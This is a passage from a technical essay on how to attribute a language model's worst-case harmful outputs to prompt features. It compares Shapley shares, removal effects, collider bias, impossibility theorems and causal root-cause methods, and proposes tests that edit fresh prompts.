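- the model version, the system prompt, the temperature and the number of answers per prompt
- which of the three versions of ES the shares divide
- the judge, its agreement with people on the tail answers, and examples of answers at several severity levels
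- examples of prompts before and after each feature was removed, with the number that could not be rewritten
- the shares for the rest of the prompt, exact wording and chance, next to those of the features
- standard errors, and the shares under at least one other severity scale.

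## Does a large share of tail risk show that a feature causes the harm?

A large share of ES does not show that a feature causes the harm. Someone who reads that a feature accounts for half of ES might conclude that it is common in the worst outputs, that strengthening it would raise ES, that removing it would lower ES, or that it causes the harmful outputs. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

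### Share, sensitivity, removal effect and cause

The table uses Example B with the harmless misspelling that always accompanies the odd phrasing. ES covers the worst five outputs and equals 52.

| | Rude tone | Odd phrasing | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in all 1,000 prompts | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Frequency in the worst five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rise in ES if the feature is 10% stronger | 5.2 | 5 | 0 |
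| Fall in ES without the feature | 52 | 50 | 0 |
| Shapley share, absent features set to zero | 27 | 25 | 0 |

All three features are present in all of the worst outputs, but the misspelling has no effect. The removal effects of the other two add up to 102, although ES is 52, because each includes the 50 points from their interaction. A developer who took the phrasing's share of 25 as the benefit of filtering it out would expect ES to fall by 25, when it would actually fall by 50.

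Shares can also exaggerate the benefit of removing a feature. Suppose either feature alone is enough for a severity of 50, five prompts contain both, and the rest contain neither. Each feature again has a Shapley share of 25, but removing only one leaves ES at 50. Removing a feature with a share of 25 can therefore lower ES by 50 or not at all.

Whether a removal effect is causal depends on how the analyst obtains it. If the analyst edits the prompts and runs the language model again, the change in ES is an effect of the edit. If the analyst only sets the feature to zero in a statistical model fitted to past scores, the result is a prediction, and it will be wrong if the fitted model relies on something that is only correlated with the cause. Even editing the prompts shows only how the language model responds, not what would happen if a developer blocked the feature and users found another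 way to ask.

### How selecting the worst outputs misleads

Features that are independent in the whole population can look closely related in the tail. Suppose features *a* and *b* are independent, each occurs in 10% of 10,000 prompts, and each adds 50 to the severity. The worst 1% of outputs come from the 100 prompts with both features. Someone who read only these prompts would think that *a* and *b* always occur together, although only 10% of all prompts with *a* contain *b*. The worst 19% come from the 1,900 prompts with at least one of the features. In this group, every prompt without *a* contains *b*, so the features seem to exclude each other, with a correlation of −0.9.

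Statisticians call this collider bias, and it also distorts estimates of effects. Within the worst 19%, prompts with *a* have an average severity of 55 and prompts without it average 50, so a comparison inside the tail suggests that *a* adds 5, when it actually adds 50. Euler shares avoid this error if the amounts come from the model itself or from a fit to all the prompts, but not if the analyst estimates them from the tail alone.

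Selection also affects how many causes a bad output seems to have. *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events* (Haghighat and Janzing, 2026) considers an outcome that is the sum of independent causes with the same distribution. If the causes are normally distributed, an extreme total usually comes from all of them being high together. With ten such causes, a total at the 99.9% level means that they average just under one standard deviation above their mean. If the causes have sufficiently heavy tails, an extreme total usually comes from a single extreme cause. Both results assume that the analyst picked the worst cases from an unchanged population. If several features become extreme because something changed, such as a new group of users, it makes more sense to look for a common cause.

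### A proxy for an unrecorded feature

The misspelling in Example B received no share when absent features were set to zero, because the model ignored it. But a feature that doesn't cause the harm can receive a share if the severity model is fitted to data that omit the real cause. Suppose the data omit the odd phrasing in Example A but include a misspelling that occurs in eight of the ten prompts with that phrasing and in two others. Half of the prompts in each group are rude.

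A linear regression on the tone and the misspelling then estimates that the misspelling adds 39.9. Eight of the ten worst outputs contain it, so its Euler share is 31.9 out of an ES of 51. The tone receives 1, the intercept 0.1, and the residual 18. But correcting the spelling in every prompt would leave ES at 51. No absence rule solves this problem, because the fitted model uses the misspelling.

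*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about correlated features. If one feature matters more than another in some models but less in other, equally accurate models, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and put every pair of features in order. This holds whether the ranking concerns the mean or ES. A ranking that ties the two features can be stable, but it gives no basis for choosing which one to repair.

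### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution as it would in a model containing only its own function.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that a feature's share alone may not reveal how the model reacts to changes in that feature near its current value. For ordinary neural networks and other sufficiently flexible models, no method of inferring this reaction from the shares is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

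With only one feature, completeness alone makes the feature's share equal to the score at its actual value minus the score at the baseline. Suppose a prompt has a rudeness of 5 on a scale of 10 and a severity of 50, and the baseline is a polite prompt with a severity of 0. The share is 50 whether slightly more rudeness would raise the severity or lower it. It could lower the severity if the model refuses very rude users.

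The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was whether the model was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

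Shapley shares of ES are not linear, as Example A showed, so the theorem does not cover them directly. But the one-feature argument requires only completeness. If the worst prompts all have a rudeness of 5 and the others are polite, the share of ES is again 50 in both cases, so the criticism also applies to Shapley and path-integral shares of tail risk. Input times gradient, averaged over the tail, does give the effect on ES of a small change when the scores vary smoothly.

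Defenders of Shapley values can reply that a share compares the output with a baseline and was never meant to predict small changes. This is a fair reason to report the share, but not to use it to choose repairs. The theorem also has little bearing on a feature that can only be present or absent, since such a feature has no nearby values. For that kind of feature, the useful prediction is the effect of removing it. Shapley shares also fail to predict this effect in Example B, but there the cause is the interaction.

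### When Shapley values rank the wrong feature first

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by Huang and Marques-Silva, calls a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. The paper proves that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The model predicts 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the model predicts 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. Suppose both features are 1. The first alone guarantees the prediction, yet its SHAP value is zero. Adding it before the second feature raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, adding it after the second lowers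 it from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel. The second feature has a SHAP value of 0.25, although changing it alone would not change the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues and the earlier *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attribute the problem to the coalition values, not to Shapley's formula. They replace the expected prediction with coalition values based on which features logically guarantee the prediction. That repair would be hard to apply to a language model, because almost no feature guarantees a harmful answer in every possible prompt. Another reply is that SHAP measures changes in an expected value, not whether features guarantee a prediction.

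The problem can also occur in the tail. Suppose the four kinds of prompt below are equally common, and ES covers the worst quarter.

| Severity | Ordinary phrasing | Odd phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Rude | 0 | 50 |

ES is 50, and making every prompt polite would lower it to 37.5. But tail-averaged SHAP gives the rude tone 0, because adding the tone first lowers the expected severity by 6.25 and adding it second raises it by the same amount. Shapley shares of ES do better here. When we average out absent features before computing ES, the tone receives 6.25 and the phrasing 12.5.

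The improvement holds whenever the features are independent. Knowing one more feature can't lower the ES of the averaged scores, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel. But features that play no part in the worst outputs can still receive a share, as the rude tone did in the variant of Example A where it never occurred with the odd phrasing.

### Do explanations help people decide?

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, judge cases using a model's risk score, with either one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or none. In 3,735 reviews, no kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest benefits or harms. Three kinds raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. Standard automatic measures of explanation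 quality did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

This is more a warning about confidence than a direct test of tail allocations, because the participants judged single cases, whereas a developer would use an ES allocation to choose a repair. A more direct test would give some developers each feature's share of ES and others only the worst outputs, then compare how much each group's repairs lower ES.

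### Attributing an outlier to its causes

Researchers at Amazon have developed methods that use a causal model to explain outliers. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, object that most explanations of outliers identify features that accompany them, even if a common cause is responsible for both. Their own method divides the rarity of a single outcome. For an outcome $x$, where higher values are more extreme, rarity is

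$$S(x)=-\log P(X\ge x).$$

The method requires a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which others, and an equation for each variable:

$$X_j=f_j(\text{direct causes of }X_j,\;N_j).$$

The noise term $N_j$ represents whatever the recorded causes do not explain. To find its contribution, the method replaces its value in the outlier with random draws and measures how much less likely an equally extreme outcome becomes. This change depends on which other noise terms have already been replaced, so the method averages it over all replacement orders with the Shapley formula. The contributions add up to $S(x)$.

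In Example B, a score of 52 has a probability of 0.5%, so its rarity is 5.3, using natural logarithms. It requires both a rude tone, which has a probability of one half, and an odd phrasing, which has a probability of 1 in 100. If these features are independent causes, the tone contributes $\log 2=0.69$ and the phrasing $\log 100=4.61$, or 13% and 87%. The phrasing gets the larger share because it is less common. The shares would be the same if the interaction added 5,000 instead of 50, so they explain why the output is rare, not how severe it is. They also don't predict the effect of removing a feature, since removing the tone alone prevents every score of 52 even though its share is only 13%.

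The main advantage of the causal approach is that it separates what happens at a variable from what the variable inherits from its causes. Budhathoki and colleagues illustrate this with an invented shopping website that is unusually slow for one customer. All four of its services are slow, but the method attributes 58% of the rarity to the web service itself, 40% to the database and only 1% to each of the other two, which were mostly waiting for the database.

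The most unusual variable is not always the root cause. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) describes a cause $X$ with a value of 2 and an effect $Y=X+N$ with a value of 3, where $X$ and the noise $N$ are both standard normal. $Y$ is slightly more unusual, at 2.1 standard deviations from its mean compared with 2 for $X$. But the noise is only 1, which isn't unusual, so the high value of $X$ better explains the high value of $Y$. The 2022 method attributes 74% of the rarity of $Y$ to $X$.

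Rarity contributions also differ from sensitivities. If an outcome has two normally distributed causes with equally unusual values, they receive equal contributions even if one has ten times the effect of the other. Budhathoki and colleagues say this counterintuitive behaviour fades quickly as the number of causes grows.

They tested the method on 10,000 outliers from 1,000 random linear models, where they knew which variables they had disturbed. It ranked the root causes better than simply sorting the variables by how unusual each one was. Its accuracy fell when they deleted 10% to 40% of the arrows from the assumed graph, but not below that of the simple sort. They did not test equations of the wrong form, which could reduce accuracy more.

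In a study of four days of extreme flow at an English river station, the method attributed the extremes almost entirely to the three rivers upstream. The equation was easy to justify here because most water that passes the upstream stations also reaches the one downstream.

### What the causal methods require

Euler and Shapley allocations require severity scores and either the amount each feature adds or a rule for handling absent features. They can be computed without knowing how the features came about. The method of Budhathoki and colleagues requires a causal graph, equations from which the noise can be recovered, and data on normal behaviour. For prompts, the graph would have to show, for example, whether a user's intention affects both the tone and the phrasing.

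Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, add that the method relies on regressions in the regions where outliers lie, which have little data, and that Shapley values take a lot of computation. They propose simpler methods for outliers with a single root cause. If the graph is unknown, one method picks the variable with the rarest value. In the published version, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) justify this for graphs with at most one path between any two variables, because a mild outlier is unlikely to cause a much rarer one. The single-cause assumption poorly suits harms that need two features together.

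Outliers can also help check the causal graph. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) develops statistical tests that add up how much rarer each variable's value is than those of its supposed causes, leaving out the suspected root causes. A large total is evidence against the graph.

Haghighat and Janzing avoid equations for individual outcomes and use only the probabilities that follow an intervention. Their explanation score for a cause $x$ and an event $y$ is

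$$1-\frac{\log P(y\mid \text{do}(x))}{\log P(y)},$$

where $\text{do}(x)$ means that someone sets the cause to $x$. In Example B, adding the odd phrasing to every prompt raises the probability of a 52 from 0.5% to 50%, which gives a score of 0.87. Making every prompt rude raises it only to 1%, for a score of 0.13.

The logarithm greatly changes the result. Haghighat and Janzing consider an event that needs two causes, one with a probability of one in a billion and the other 10%. The rarer cause receives 90% on the logarithmic scale, 55% from Shapley values of the mean, and 10% from its direct effect on the mean. They prefer the 90% figure because they think the much rarer cause deserves much more attention. This preference would be unhelpful to a developer who could easily prevent the more common cause.

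They also score causal stories with several steps. A language model explained an imaginary person's homelessness as a chain of five events. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability of each step given the one before. The chain scored only 0.29, mainly because one step had an estimated probability of 5%. A similar check could find a weak step in an account of why a prompt led to a harmful answer, but a high score would not prove the account true.

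Someone who only wants to know how a language model responds to a particular edit doesn't need a graph of the features, because a prompt, unlike the flow of a river, is easy to change and test again.

### Testing the explanation on fresh prompts

In a useful test, researchers write down their predictions before anyone edits the new prompts. They base predictions about removing features on the coalition values, not the shares. In Example B, with absent features set to zero, the two give very different results.

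| Feature removed | ES predicted from coalition values | ES if shares were removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 52 |
| Rude tone | 0 | 25 |
| Odd phrasing | 2 | 27 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The analyst draws fresh prompts from the same population, makes an edited copy of each prompt that contains the feature, generates new answers to both versions, and selects the worst outputs separately in each set. Editing only the prompts that did badly before would miss new harms that the edit creates and outputs that become the worst after it. It would also make useless edits look effective. In the earlier example with French and role-play prompts, an edit with no effect would have appeared to lower severity by 18, the part of ES due to chance.

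The test should use the same kind of control rewordings as the allocation, but different replacements for the feature, to avoid the advantage that Tang and colleagues' method had in their test. If the misspelling in the earlier regression really caused the harm, correcting it should lower ES from 51 to about 19. If ES stays at 51, the misspelling was only a proxy.

Adding a feature tests whether it is enough to cause harm. In Example B, adding the odd phrasing to every prompt raises the severity of the outputs to 52 for all 500 rude prompts and leaves it at 0 for the polite ones, so the phrasing causes harm only when the tone is rude. ES stays at 52 because the worst five outputs already had that score, but the mean rises from 1.25 to 26. The analyst should therefore record the mean or the number of harmful outputs along with ES.

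These tests need large samples. With 1,000 fresh prompts from the Example B population, the estimated ES before any edit averages 43 and has a standard deviation of 12. With 100,000 prompts, the average is 51 and the standard deviation is 1.3.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is clear, repeatedly running the model can work better than a complicated attribution. Removing each of 20 features in turn takes 21 versions of the prompt set, including the original, whereas computing exact Shapley shares takes about a million coalitions. Removing one feature at a time would miss pairs in which either feature alone can cause the harm, so the analyst should also remove the most suspicious features in pairs. If a repair still works, the developer can apply it to a random half of real conversations and compare ES between the halves. This comparison also shows whether users find a way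 around the repair.
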